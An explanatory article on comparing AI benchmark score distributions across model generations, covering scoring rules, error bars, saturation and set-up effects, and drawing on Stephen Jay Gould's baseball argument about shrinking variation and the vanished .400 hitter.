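# Comparing benchmark score distributions across generations of AI models

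## Scores, score distributions and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to measure what an AI model can do. Each question or task is an item, each run of a model on an item is an attempt, and the score is the percentage of items the model solves. Developers publish scores with most new models, and readers use them to judge how fast AI is improving. The usual comparison is between the best older score and the best newer one, but the top score is only one of many results and can fall while most of the others rise. Comparing two generations of models (the models released in two stated periods, or successive versions in one developer's line) therefore requires looking at the whole distribution of scores and knowing which distribution it is.

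### From attempts to a score

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a component called a scorer to give each item a 1 if the model's answer is correct and a 0 if it is wrong, missing or in the wrong format. Accuracy is the average of these numbers, so it depends on which items are included. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run with four items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and a second model acting as grader returns no readable verdict on the fourth. Only the right and wrong answers count, so accuracy is 0.5. If the crash had happened while the model was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to mark the unfinished work as incorrect, accuracy would be one third.

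If the model attempts each item several times, the evaluator must first reduce those attempts to one number per item, and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists a range of rules for doing so. If a model solves an item in two of five attempts, for example, the mean gives 0.4, the maximum gives 1 and a majority vote gives 0. The headline percentage can therefore depend on the rule, which readers of a chart may never see.

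Whatever the scoring rule, each item contributes between 0 and 1, so the average score must also fall in that range. A model that solves every item scores 100%, and a far better model can't score higher. By contrast, the composite index published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, has no maximum achievable value.

### A running example

In an invented example, five older and five newer models take the same benchmark. The older models score 20, 40, 55, 60 and 90%, and the newer models score 50, 60, 65, 70 and 85%.

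| | Older models | Newer models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| 25% quantile | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Median | 55 | 65 | +10 |
| 75% quantile | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Top score | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| Mean | 53 | 66 | +13 |
| Standard deviation | 23.2 | 11.6 | −11.6 |

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. A quantile is the score below which a stated share of the distribution lies, and the median is the 50% quantile, here the middle of the five scores. With so few models, the other quantiles depend on a convention; the table uses the common one that places the second-lowest score at 25%. The standard deviation measures spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and here it halves exactly.

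The newer models' mean score is 13 points higher, and every quantile in the table up to 75% is higher too, but a report that quoted only the top score would show a five-point decline. One older model in five reaches 90% and no newer one does, so the newer set does not stochastically dominate the older one, which would require it to do at least as well at every threshold.

### Four distributions, four top ends

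The ten invented scores form a distribution over models. Writers on AI progress also use "the distribution of scores" for one model's results across items, repeated attempts or benchmarks, and the "top end" means something different in each case.

A single model's score already summarises a distribution over items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven correct answers. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, while Smaug did better on logical deduction about three objects. Models with similar scores can also differ within a single task. On 250 items about humorous edits to names, two smaller models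 got 109 and 113 right, but one led by about 30 percentage points where the correct option was A and the other by about 35 where it was C. The top end of a model's distribution consists of the hardest items it solves. One attempt per item records only whether the answer was right, so an evaluator needs repeated attempts or an outside estimate of each item's difficulty to see that top end.

Repeated attempts by the same model also form a distribution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent here is a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The same agent's lowest and highest runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five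 attempts (pass@5), and only 15.5% in all five. Pass@5 measures what an agent achieves when somebody can pick out its best attempt, and here it is more than 18 points above the average score.

Overall scores hide much of this instability, because lucky and unlucky attempts on different items partly cancel out. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range agent five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 in its overall quality index, on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, an agent's result on a given task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while its score on the whole benchmark varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points. Even so, the best agent scored 34.6, 32.7 and 40.2% in three rounds, so a developer who published only the best round would have reported a score more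 than four points above the mean.

The top of a generation's score distribution is a single model's score, and the frontier (the most capable models available at a given date) is the group of models nearest to it. The top score depends on how many models the comparison includes, because adding a model can raise it but never lower it. Adding a batch of small, cheap models, however, can lower the mean even though no model has got worse. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, from Epoch AI's index, that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, so a one-year "generation" is likely to contain several leaders. The leaders have also drawn closer together, at least in users' judgments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the spread among the top four models on Arena, a leaderboard based on human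 votes between pairs of answers, as about 97 rating points in the previous year's edition and fewer than 25 in March 2026.

Finally, a single model has a distribution of scores across benchmarks, with the highest on whichever test suits it best. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two benchmarks of ordinary computer use. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 91.6% on OSWorld and 76.9% on its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. A model's results can vary much more on tests borrowed from human psychology. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) places Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, at the 99.9th percentile of the human norm for verbal comprehension and at the 10th for perceptual reasoning. Developers can affect how much of this distribution the public sees by choosing which benchmarks to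 announce.

### How far chance moves a score

Part of any difference between two scores comes from luck: the benchmark's authors might have picked other items, and the model might have answered the same items differently on another day. The standard error estimates the typical size of that luck. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, on *n* independent items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

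SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ),

and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval.

GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. The standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 164), or 3.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 60 to 74%. GPT-5 scored 93.4%, and the same formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The error is smaller because *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score, is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0 and 100%. The formula is unreliable very close to either bound. A score of 99% on 164 items gives an interval that extends to an impossible 100.5%, and a perfect score gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never get an item wrong. For right-or-wrong items, UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100%.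 For the 99% score, it runs from roughly 96.0 to 99.8%.

The width of a score's confidence interval depends on the number of items in the benchmark as well as on the score itself. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, computed these intervals for small models during training. The intervals averaged plus or minus 8.3 points on COPA, which has 100 items, and 0.72 points on MMLU, which has 14,042.

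Suppose the invented benchmark had as many items as HumanEval. The difference between the older top score of 90% and the newer one of 85% would then have a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% margin of about 7, so the five-point fall could be due to chance. Bringing the margin below five points would take roughly 335 items. Comparing the two models item by item also reduces the standard error, because models tend to struggle with the same items and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. By Miller's formula for paired comparisons, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' item scores halves the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error), if both sets of scores have the same spread.

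The formula assumes that the items are a random sample from a larger population of similar ones. If some items are related, such as several questions about the same passage, the true error can be much larger. On the reading test DROP, Miller found an error of 1.34 points where the simple formula gave 0.44. Some readers, however, care only about the items on the test. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly those items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all items of that kind. Two models may differ reliably in benchmark accuracy and still be indistinguishable in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy have to account for chance in the choice of items.

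Making more attempts at each item reduces only the random variation between attempts. In one of Miller's illustrations, the chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from zero to one. Compared with one attempt per item, two attempts lower the variance of the score by a third and four lower it by half. More attempts can never remove more than two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Few published comparisons do even this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that evaluators have largely reported scores without error bars, although a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

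### Three generations without a common test

With enough items and attempts, one benchmark can be used to compare two neighbouring generations, but across three or more it tends to saturate, meaning that the best models score near 100%. Epoch AI faced this problem when it asked whether the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 matched the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had scored more than a trivial amount were saturated before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and its o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval.

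According to Obsolete, GPT-3 solved none of the problems in HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The gain fell from 67 points to 26, but only 33 points remained after GPT-4, so no successor could have repeated the first gain. The smaller second gain therefore does not show that progress slowed. Newer, harder tests do not solve this problem, because old models often have no results on them. Obsolete reports finding a GPT-4 score for only one of the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite, and that score came from a later version of the model.

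Epoch AI got around the problem by using different benchmarks for the two steps, choosing tests that the AI community cited widely in each period and on which the earlier model had struggled. Both steps then look dramatic. Epoch presents this as a picture of how progress felt at the time, which is fair, but the selection rule guarantees that each step starts low on its scale. Because the two gains are measured on different tests, their ratio means little. For three of the benchmarks, Epoch also had no result from the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and used the earliest later version it could find, in one case from April 2024. If the later versions were better, the comparison understates the gain to GPT-5, which is why Epoch calls these figures a loose lower bound. It adds that raw percentage points are an imperfect unit, since going from 90 to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50 to 55%.

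### Matching the set-up

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different tests. Epoch AI's newsletter article on why benchmarking is hard divides the sources of variation into the benchmark's set-up (the prompt, sampling settings, scaffold, computing environment and scoring) and the way the evaluator accesses the model. For agents, the scaffold matters most. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, more than many claimed gains between generations. The set of items can also differ. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the benchmark's 500 items because of technical problems.

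The danger is smaller on simpler tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. One model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions.

The set-up also includes how much a model reasons before it acts. Aggarwal and colleagues changed only the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash Preview, keeping the scaffold and tasks fixed. Its OSWorld score was 33.6% at low effort, 57.6% at medium and 59.6% at high. An older model at high effort could easily beat a newer one at low effort, and a chart that omitted the setting would show a regression.

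The effect of model access is harder to see from outside. Many companies host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that its score depended on the host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch's test counted as failures, and one ignored the requested reasoning effort. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. Hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, so a comparison made in the first days after a release may be biased against the newer generation.

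## Gould's argument about shrinking variation in baseball

People disagree about what a lower top score means, even when two generations take the same test under the same conditions. The best-known argument that top scores can fall while performance improves comes from baseball. In 1941 Ted Williams of the Boston Red Sox got a hit in 40.6% of his official times at bat, and nobody in the American or National League has reached 40% since. Stephen Jay Gould (1941–2002), a palaeontologist at Harvard, argued that players stopped reaching 40% because baseball got better. He published the idea in a magazine in 1983 and developed it in *Full House* (1996), a book about trends in baseball and evolution.

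A batting average is a player's hits divided by his official times at bat. Baseball writers give it to three decimal places, so 40% is .400. Fewer than one player in ten reaches .300 in a season.

### The argument, premise by premise

Gould begins by claiming that players improved. The United States had 76 million people in 1900, and the major leagues admitted only white men. By 1990 the population had reached 249 million, and teams recruited players of every race from many countries. According to Dan Fox of Baseball Prospectus, the average player by the mid-2000s was also more than two inches taller and 20 pounds heavier than in the early twentieth century.

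Batting averages can't confirm this improvement, because batters face pitchers and fielders who may have improved just as much. Gould therefore looked for a statistic that doesn't depend on an improving opponent and chose the fielding average, the share of balls that a fielder handles without an error. For regular players in the National League, it rose from .8872 in the 1870s to .9774 in the 1970s. The average for the five best fielders of each season rose from .9622 to .9968 over the same period.

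The argument also depends on a limit to what human muscle and bone can do, which Gould called the "right wall" because it stands at the high end of a chart. Records in timed sports usually fall quickly in a sport's early decades and then level off, which suggests that such a wall exists. Gould thought the greatest players of every era stood close to the wall, while the average player began far from it and had much more room to improve. Dawson (1996), in *Variation on an evolutionary theme*, quotes Gould's conclusion: "The best hitters of today can't be worse than .400 hitters of the past."

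Batting averages didn't rise as players improved because hitting and pitching improved together, and rule makers kept the two in balance. In 1968, pitchers were so dominant that the American League's average fell to .230. The leagues then lowered the pitcher's mound and shrank the strike zone, and averages recovered the next year. Gould cited the stable mean of about .260 as evidence against the popular theory that travel, night games and fresh relief pitchers had made hitting harder. Adams (1981), in *The Probability of the League Leader Batting .400*, had already pointed out that such burdens affect all batters, so they should lower the league average as well.

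Because the mean batting average stayed steady, only a change in spread could have removed the highest averages. In his 1983 article *Losing the Edge*, Gould compared the five highest and five lowest averages of each season with the league average. The gap at the top shrank from .091 in the nineteenth century to .081 from 1901 to 1930 and .069 over the next five decades. The gap at the bottom also shrank, from .071 to .054 during the nineteenth century and then to the mid-.030s, though it widened again in the 1970s after both leagues had added teams.

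For a later study, Gould's research assistant calculated the standard deviation among regular players for every season up to 1980. The table lists the standard deviations Gould reported alongside league averages and counts of .400 seasons compiled by the economist Miceli (2005) in *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball and the Paradoxical Disappearance of the .400 Hitter*.

| Period | League average | .400 seasons | Standard deviation, by year |
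|---|---|---|---|
| 1876–1890 | .259 | 12 | last above .050 in 1886 |
| 1891–1900 | .280 | 10 | mostly .040 to .050 |
| 1901–1910 | .253 | 1 | above .035 at least to 1906 |
| 1911–1920 | .259 | 4 | last above .040 in 1911 |
| 1921–1930 | .288 | 7 | .030 to .040 |
| 1931–1940 | .277 | 0 | last at .037 in 1937 |
| 1941–1950 | .261 | 1 | last at .035 in 1941 |
| 1951–1980 | .250 to .259 | 0 | .0285 to .0343 |
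| 1981–2000 | .259 to .266 | 0 | after Gould's series |

The 1930s are the most telling row. The league average was well above its usual level, and still nobody hit .400.

How likely a player is to hit .400 depends on how many standard deviations .400 is above the mean. Fox puts this distance at 2.7 for regular players in the 1920s and 3.98 for those in the 1990s. On a bell curve, about one season in 290 would reach .400 with the 1920s figure, and one in 29,000 with the 1990s figure. Sixteen teams with eight regular batters each produce 1,280 player-seasons in a decade, so the bell curve predicts four or five .400 averages for the 1920s, when there were seven. For the 1990s, with about 28 teams, it predicts less than 0.1.

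### Extremes and changes in variance

Gould generalized the baseball case in *Trends as changes in variance*, his 1988 presidential address to the Paleontological Society. He argued that trends in a group's history are often only changes in variance (the square of the standard deviation), but that people tend to follow the group's extreme members or its average and look for a force that moved them. He called the loss of .400 hitting a "decrease trend" and paired it with an "increase trend" from the fossil record. Planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea organisms with shells, branched three times from a few small species into many. Body size appeared to increase each time, and Gould attributed this to the growing number of species rather than to steady selection for size.

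The increasing trend depends on a limit at the low end, which Gould called a "left wall". His broadest example is life as a whole, which began close to the simplest possible form, so random change could extend its range only towards greater complexity. The most complex organisms grew more complex while bacteria remained the most common form of life. Gould also had a personal reason to think about such walls, because in 1982 he learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a cancer with a median survival of eight months. Nobody can survive for less than zero months, but some patients live for many years, as Gould did for another twenty, so the distribution has a long tail on the right. Benchmarks also have a left wall, at zero or at the score expected from guessing.

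### Testing the premises

Part of the spread in batting averages in any season is luck, and luck matters more when the season is short. Gould warned that schedules in the 1870s ran to only 65 to 85 games. The standard-error formula for right-or-wrong items also applies to at-bats, and it gives a .260 hitter a standard error of .025 over 300 at-bats and .020 over 500. If those are typical totals for the 1870s and the modern game, subtracting the variance due to luck from the total variance leaves a spread in skill that falls from about .043 to .024, while the raw standard deviation falls from .050 to .031. Longer seasons therefore explain little of the decline.

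Leonard (1995), in *The decline of the .400 Hitter*, inferred from Gould's model that a maturing sport should also lose variation in other statistics, and set out to test this. Several analyses fit this prediction. According to Bill James Online, the standard deviation of walks (free advances to first base after four bad pitches) fell significantly among regular players from the 1950s to the 1980s. Fox extended Gould's series to 2006, dividing each standard deviation by the mean to allow for small changes in the league average. Variation kept falling in batting averages and in two measures that give more credit for power. Gould himself found that extremes had also become rarer in pitching. All but nine of the hundred lowest earned run averages for a season (the runs a pitcher concedes per nine innings, excluding those due to fielding errors) date from before 1920.

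The Triple Crown fits Gould's argument less well. A batter wins it by leading his league in batting average, home runs and runs batted in. Andres, in *Can Stephen Jay Gould's theory explain why there were no batting Triple Crowns ...*, counts nine winners in the 34 seasons before 1967 and one since, which seems to fit the argument. But the pitchers' Triple Crown had seven winners in those 34 seasons and has had ten since 1967, so it did not become noticeably rarer. This is weak evidence either way, because a Triple Crown depends on rank. Somebody leads the league in each category however narrow the spread, and only the frequency with which the same player leads all three can change.

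The timing is a more serious difficulty. Gould attributed the change to the slow spread of better methods, which implies a gradual decline. But statisticians who analysed each year's highest batting average found that a single break in the 1940s fitted the data better than smooth change. Their result counts against a gradual decline, but less clearly against a shrinking spread, because a season's top average also depends on the mean. In Miceli's figures, the league average fell from .277 in the 1930s to .261 in the 1940s. The gaps Gould published in 1983 also fall in steps. Variation could have shrunk abruptly if the mix of players changed, as it did when the major leagues admitted Black players in 1947.

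Gould's evidence on variation also doesn't show whether play improved or declined. He wrote that he couldn't think of a reason why a general shrinkage should record the worsening of anything, but a decline in play could also shrink variation. If all batters and pitchers had become worse together, and the best had declined most, the mean would have stayed near .260 and the highest averages would have disappeared. Determining whether play improved requires evidence other than batting averages.

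Some of that evidence comes from players who appear in consecutive seasons. If the same hitters do worse the following year, the league may have become harder. Fox recounts that Nate Silver used this method to rate the difficulty of each league, with the American League of 1975 set at 1. The American League of 1927 was rated 0.846 and the National League of 2005 was rated 1.167. The method has two biases that make leagues seem to get harder. Players decline with age, and those who keep their places have often just had a lucky season. The analyst Tom Tango adjusted for both and concluded that improvement had slowed, particularly in the last 30 to 40 years. Berry, Reese and Larkey (1999) linked overlapping careers across the whole history of several sports, and they also had to model ageing.

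Fox adds a test that partly avoids this problem. Teams choose pitchers for their pitching, so pitchers' batting should change little and can serve as a rough fixed reference. Pitchers' batting has declined relative to other players' since 1871, though after about 1946 it declined at less than half the earlier rate. Together with the fielding figures, this decline makes Gould's claim that play improved credible without relying on the narrower spread.

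His stable mean has held up less well in recent seasons. Baseball-Reference's *Major League Baseball Batting Year-by-Year Averages* gives .252 for 2019, when about 26% of at-bats ended in a strikeout. Bickel (2003), in *Why It's So Hard to Hit .400*, showed why strikeouts matter by splitting the batting average into two skills. If home runs count as balls in play, then

batting average = (1 − strikeouts per at-bat) × hits per ball in play.

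To hit .400, a batter with the 2019 strikeout rate needs to hit .538 on the balls he puts in play, and the league hit .339. A batter who strikes out in only 5% of his at-bats needs .421. Even .300 has become rare. McAdam (2026), in *Death of the .300 Hitter*, reports that only seven qualified hitters reached it in 2025, and he blames faster and more varied pitching, data-based defensive positioning, and teams' preference for power. Gould rejected similar explanations for the disappearance of .400 hitting. They are stronger now that the league average has fallen, but the decline in .300 hitting came decades after Williams.

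### Screening out the weakest players

Miceli accepts Gould's conclusion but gives a simpler account of how it could come about. In his model each player has an ability *q*, between the lowest level in the league, *q*<sub>L</sub>, and the highest, *q*<sub>H</sub>. If *f*(*q*) describes how common each level of ability is, the average ability is

*q*<sub>A</sub> = ∫ *q* *f*(*q*) d*q* / ∫ *f*(*q*) d*q*,

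with both integrals running from *q*<sub>L</sub> to *q*<sub>H</sub>. A player's batting average rises with *q*/*q*<sub>A</sub>, his ability relative to the league's. Better scouting, minor leagues and college baseball keep weak players out, which raises *q*<sub>L</sub> and therefore *q*<sub>A</sub>. The best player's ability stays the same, but his ratio *q*<sub>H</sub>/*q*<sub>A</sub> falls, and his batting average falls with it.

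Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 30 to 100 and a player of average ability always hits .260. The average ability is 65, so the best player hits .260 × 100/65, or .400. If teams stop hiring anyone below 50, average ability rises to 75 even though no player has improved, and the best player's batting average falls to .347. The lowest batting average in the league rises from .120 to .173.

The model also predicts that extreme averages should return when *q*<sub>L</sub> falls or *q*<sub>H</sub> rises. New teams lower *q*<sub>L</sub> because they have to hire weaker players, and performance-enhancing drugs raise *q*<sub>H</sub>. Gould had expected the expansions of the 1960s to widen the spread and was surprised that he could detect the effect only among the lowest averages. Because Miceli's model assumes that the best players' ability stayed constant, it can't be evidence that modern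 stars match the old ones.

### Full House Modeling

Comparing individual players across eras takes more than comparing the spread of performance in each era. In *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling*, Yan, Burgos and colleagues (2024) rate each player by how far he stood above his contemporaries and how many people he had to surpass to get into the league.

The method assumes that talent has the same distribution in every era, that the major leagues contain the most talented people available, and that more talented players get better results. The season's best batter therefore counts as the most talented person in the talent pool. On a bell curve, one person in a million lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean and one in ten million lies more than 5.20 above it, so increasing the pool from one million to ten million people raises the estimate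 of the best batter's talent.

Rank alone wouldn't show how far a leader was ahead of the other players, so the model converts each batting average into a percentile of that season's distribution. The ordinary calculation would put every leader at 100%, which implies the greatest talent possible. To avoid this, the model uses the highest few averages to estimate how far the distribution could have extended. The further ahead a leader is, the closer the percentile is to 100. The model then finds the talent level at that percentile of the distribution expected for the best person in a talent pool the size of the one in the player's season. To estimate what the player would have hit in another season, it reverses these steps using that season's averages and talent pool.

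Ty Cobb had a higher batting average in 1911 than Tony Gwynn had in 1997, but the model gives Gwynn the higher talent score. Yan and colleagues varied their assumptions and data processing, and Gwynn still scored higher in the great majority of versions. On overall value to a team, the model ranks Barry Bonds and Willie Mays above Babe Ruth. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results follow from their estimate of the talent pool. The high rank of modern players is therefore not independent evidence for Gould, because the model is built on the assumption that a larger pool produces better players at the top.

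### From batting averages to benchmarks

Miceli contrasts baseball players, who compete against each other, with runners and swimmers, who compete against the clock and whose times have steadily fallen. A fixed benchmark works like the clock. Its items do not get harder when models improve, and nobody adjusts them to bring the mean back to its old level.

The top score always equals the mean plus the gap between the two, so

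change in top score = change in mean + change in gap.

In Gould's account of batting, the mean hardly changes, so the top average must fall when the gap between it and the mean narrows. On a fixed benchmark, the top score falls only if this gap narrows by more than the mean rises. In the invented example of ten models, the mean rose by 13 points and the gap shrank by 18, from 37 to 19, so the top score fell by five.

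Gould's fielding averages are a much better parallel for benchmark scores, because they also measure success at an unopposed task on a scale that ends at 100%. Between the 1870s and the 1970s, the National League mean rose by .0902 and the gap between the mean and the average of the five best fielders narrowed by .0556, as Gould expected. The average of those five still rose by .0346 and never fell from one decade to the next.

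Gould's defence of modern hitters does not apply to a model that scores below its predecessor on a fixed benchmark. A modern batter who hits .350 can be as good as a .400 hitter of 1911, because he faces better pitching. A newer model that scores 85% where an older one scored 90% was tested on the same items, so it is worse at that test unless chance, a different set-up or faulty items account for the difference.

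In batting, the right wall is a limit on what players can do and corresponds to no particular average, whereas on a benchmark it is the maximum score and does not limit the models themselves. According to *A game without odds* in Times Higher Education, hitters could move baseball's wall only by evolving a new adaptation or getting the rules changed in their favor. AI developers do not face this biological limit, since they can build a larger model or train it differently.

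For the same reason, scores can bunch near 100% without the performers becoming alike. In the 1870s the average National League fielder made errors on 11.3% of his chances and the five best on 3.8%, about a third as many. By the 1970s the rates were 2.3% and 0.3%, so the best made about a seventh as many errors as the average player, even though the gap in fielding average had shrunk by about three quarters.

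Gould's explanation of why variation shrinks may apply better to AI models than his explanation of why the best batting averages fell. He expected competitors to copy any superior method until little difference remained, and AI developers can copy one another too. Removing the weakest models from a leaderboard, like screening out weak players, raises the mean and usually narrows the spread without any model changing. This doesn't change the top score on a fixed benchmark, whereas screening in Miceli's league would lower the best player's average.

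Full House Modeling applies only partly to AI models. An AI model's distance from its contemporaries is easy to calculate, but there is no obvious equivalent of baseball's talent pool. Developers design their models, often from earlier ones, so a new model is not a random draw from a population whose distribution of talent stays constant.

### Where the opponent moves

Gould's reasoning does apply to AI measures that compare models with one another, such as the share of head-to-head contests a model wins. Every win is another model's loss, so if all models play equally often and ties count as half, the average win rate is exactly 50% in every generation. Baseball's rulemakers never held the mean that steady. When the other models catch up, the leader's win rate falls even if the leader has improved.

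Ratings on Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, indicate the size of this effect. On the usual rating scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of their contests. Stanford HAI's previous edition gave a gap of about 97 points across the top four models, at which the leader should beat the fourth model in about 64% of votes. In March 2026 the gap was at most 25 points, which lowers that share to below 54%. Either better models at the back or weaker ones at the front could produce that change, so the ratings gap, like Gould's standard deviations, does not show whether performance rose or fell.

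The top rating can climb even as the leader's win rate against its contemporaries falls. This can happen if old models stay in the contest unchanged and one of them keeps a fixed rating, because a stronger newcomer can then exceed every earlier rating. Even with that fixed rating, the measurement can shift, because voters may ask harder questions or expect better answers as models improve.

An index that is re-based for each generation can reproduce the batting paradox exactly. If each generation's mean score is set to 100 for the ten invented models, the older leader, with 90% against a mean of 53%, has an index of 170, and the newer leader, with 85% against a mean of 66%, has an index of 129. If the newer leader had scored 95% instead, the mean would be 68% and the leader's index 140. The leading index would then still fall from 170 to 140, although the best raw score would rise five points,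 from 90% to 95%.

However, an index that also divides by the standard deviation cannot show whether the spread has shrunk, because it gives every generation a standard deviation of one. On that scale, the original leaders are 1.60 and 1.64 standard deviations above their means, so the newer one appears slightly more exceptional despite its lower score.

Successive editions of a benchmark can have a similar effect without any formula. When models approach 100%, test designers often publish a harder version, much as baseball's rulemakers moved the mound. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored almost 15 points lower on OSWorld 2.0 than on the original OSWorld. A chart that always used the current edition could stay level for years while models improved.

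AI researchers can correct for this more easily than baseball historians can. Ty Cobb can't bat against a modern pitcher, and players whose careers span two eras age between them. If a developer keeps an old model available, an evaluator can run it and its successors on the new edition of a benchmark, with the same scaffold and settings, and measure the change directly.

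## When the top score falls while the average rises

A narrowing gap between the best model and the mean can lower the top score while the mean rises, but so can luck, a changed scale, unequal numbers of models, or differences in what the models are good at.

### The expected top score

Suppose the scores in a generation roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that one model scores below *x* is Φ((*x* − μ)/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. If the models are independent, the chance that all *n* of them score below *x* is that number raised to the power *n*. This gives the distribution of the top score, and its average is

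expected top score = μ + *c*(*n*) × σ,

with *c*(*n*) = ∫ *z* *n* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*z*, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The factor *c*(*n*) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* models exceeds the mean on average. It grows quickly at first and then very slowly. The table applies it to an older generation with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points, and a newer one with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 6.

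| Models in each generation | *c*(*n*) | Expected top, older | Expected top, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 68.5 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1 | 79.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 88.0 | 81.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 93.7 | 83.5 |

With up to four models in each generation, the expected top score rises, and with five or more it falls, although the two distributions are the same in every row. For generations of equal size, the condition for a fall is

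*c*(*n*) × (σ<sub>old</sub> − σ<sub>new</sub>) > μ<sub>new</sub> − μ<sub>old</sub>.

The mean rises by 10 points and the standard deviation shrinks by 9, so the expected top score falls only if *c*(*n*) exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11. Under the two bell curves, the newer generation has a larger share of models above any threshold up to about 77%, and the older one has a larger share above any higher threshold. About 95% of newer models pass 60%, compared with half of the older ones, but only one newer model in 160 passes 85%, compared with one older model in 21.

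These are averages, and a single pair of generations can turn out differently. With twenty models in each, the older generation would have the higher top score in about 79% of comparisons, and the newer one would have both the higher top score and the higher mean in the other 21%.

If the newer generation has fewer models, its top score can fall without any change in the distribution. With a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected top score is 88% for twenty models and 77% for five. These figures assume that models are independent, which real models aren't. A developer may release several versions of one model within a few months, and these near-copies raise the expected top score less than the same number of unrelated models would.

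A generation's top score can't be lower than its mean, so the top score can't fall once the new mean reaches the old top. If the old top was 88%, a new generation with a mean of 88% must include at least one model that scores 88% or higher. More precisely, for any *n* scores with standard deviation σ, however they are distributed, the top score is at least σ/√(*n* − 1) and at most σ√(*n* − 1) above the mean. For twenty models with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 6 points, the top score must therefore be between 71.4% and 96.2%. A chart of the best score to date can't fall, because a lower new score doesn't replace the record.

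The bell-curve formula is rough for small sets of models. For the five older and five newer models in the invented example, it gives expected top scores of 79.9% and 79.5%, a fall of about half a point. The actual top scores were 90% and 85%, mainly because one older model was so far ahead of the others. With only five models, a single exceptional one can affect the top score more than the general narrowing of the spread does.

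### How much a ceiling compresses scores

It is tempting to attribute any narrowing of scores to the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score it allows. A ceiling does limit the spread, and the Bhatia–Davis inequality says by how much:

σ² ≤ (ceiling − μ)(μ − floor).

Every score *x* lies between the floor and the ceiling, so the product (ceiling − *x*)(*x* − floor) is never negative. Its average, (ceiling − μ)(μ − floor) − σ², therefore can't be negative either.

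On a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100%, scores with a mean of 95% can have a standard deviation of up to 21.8 points (the square root of 5 × 95), which is more than the older generation's 15 points in the table. This limit falls to 9.9 points at a mean of 99% and to 3.2 points at 99.9%. The mean would have to be above 99.6% for the ceiling alone to force the standard deviation down to 6 points.

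The inequality allows so much spread because scores reach its limit only when each one is at the floor or the ceiling. For a mean of 95%, nineteen out of twenty models would have to solve everything and the twentieth nothing. No real set of models looks like that, so in practice scores often bunch together well before the inequality requires it. The maximum score alone can't explain this earlier bunching, so the explanation must also include something about the models, such as how similar they are.

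The same inequality helps in judging chance error. Right-or-wrong items score exactly 0 or 1, which gives the largest possible variance for a given average. If a benchmark gives partial credit between 0 and 1, the usual standard-error formula with *s*(1 − *s*) therefore gives an upper limit, and the true error is often smaller.

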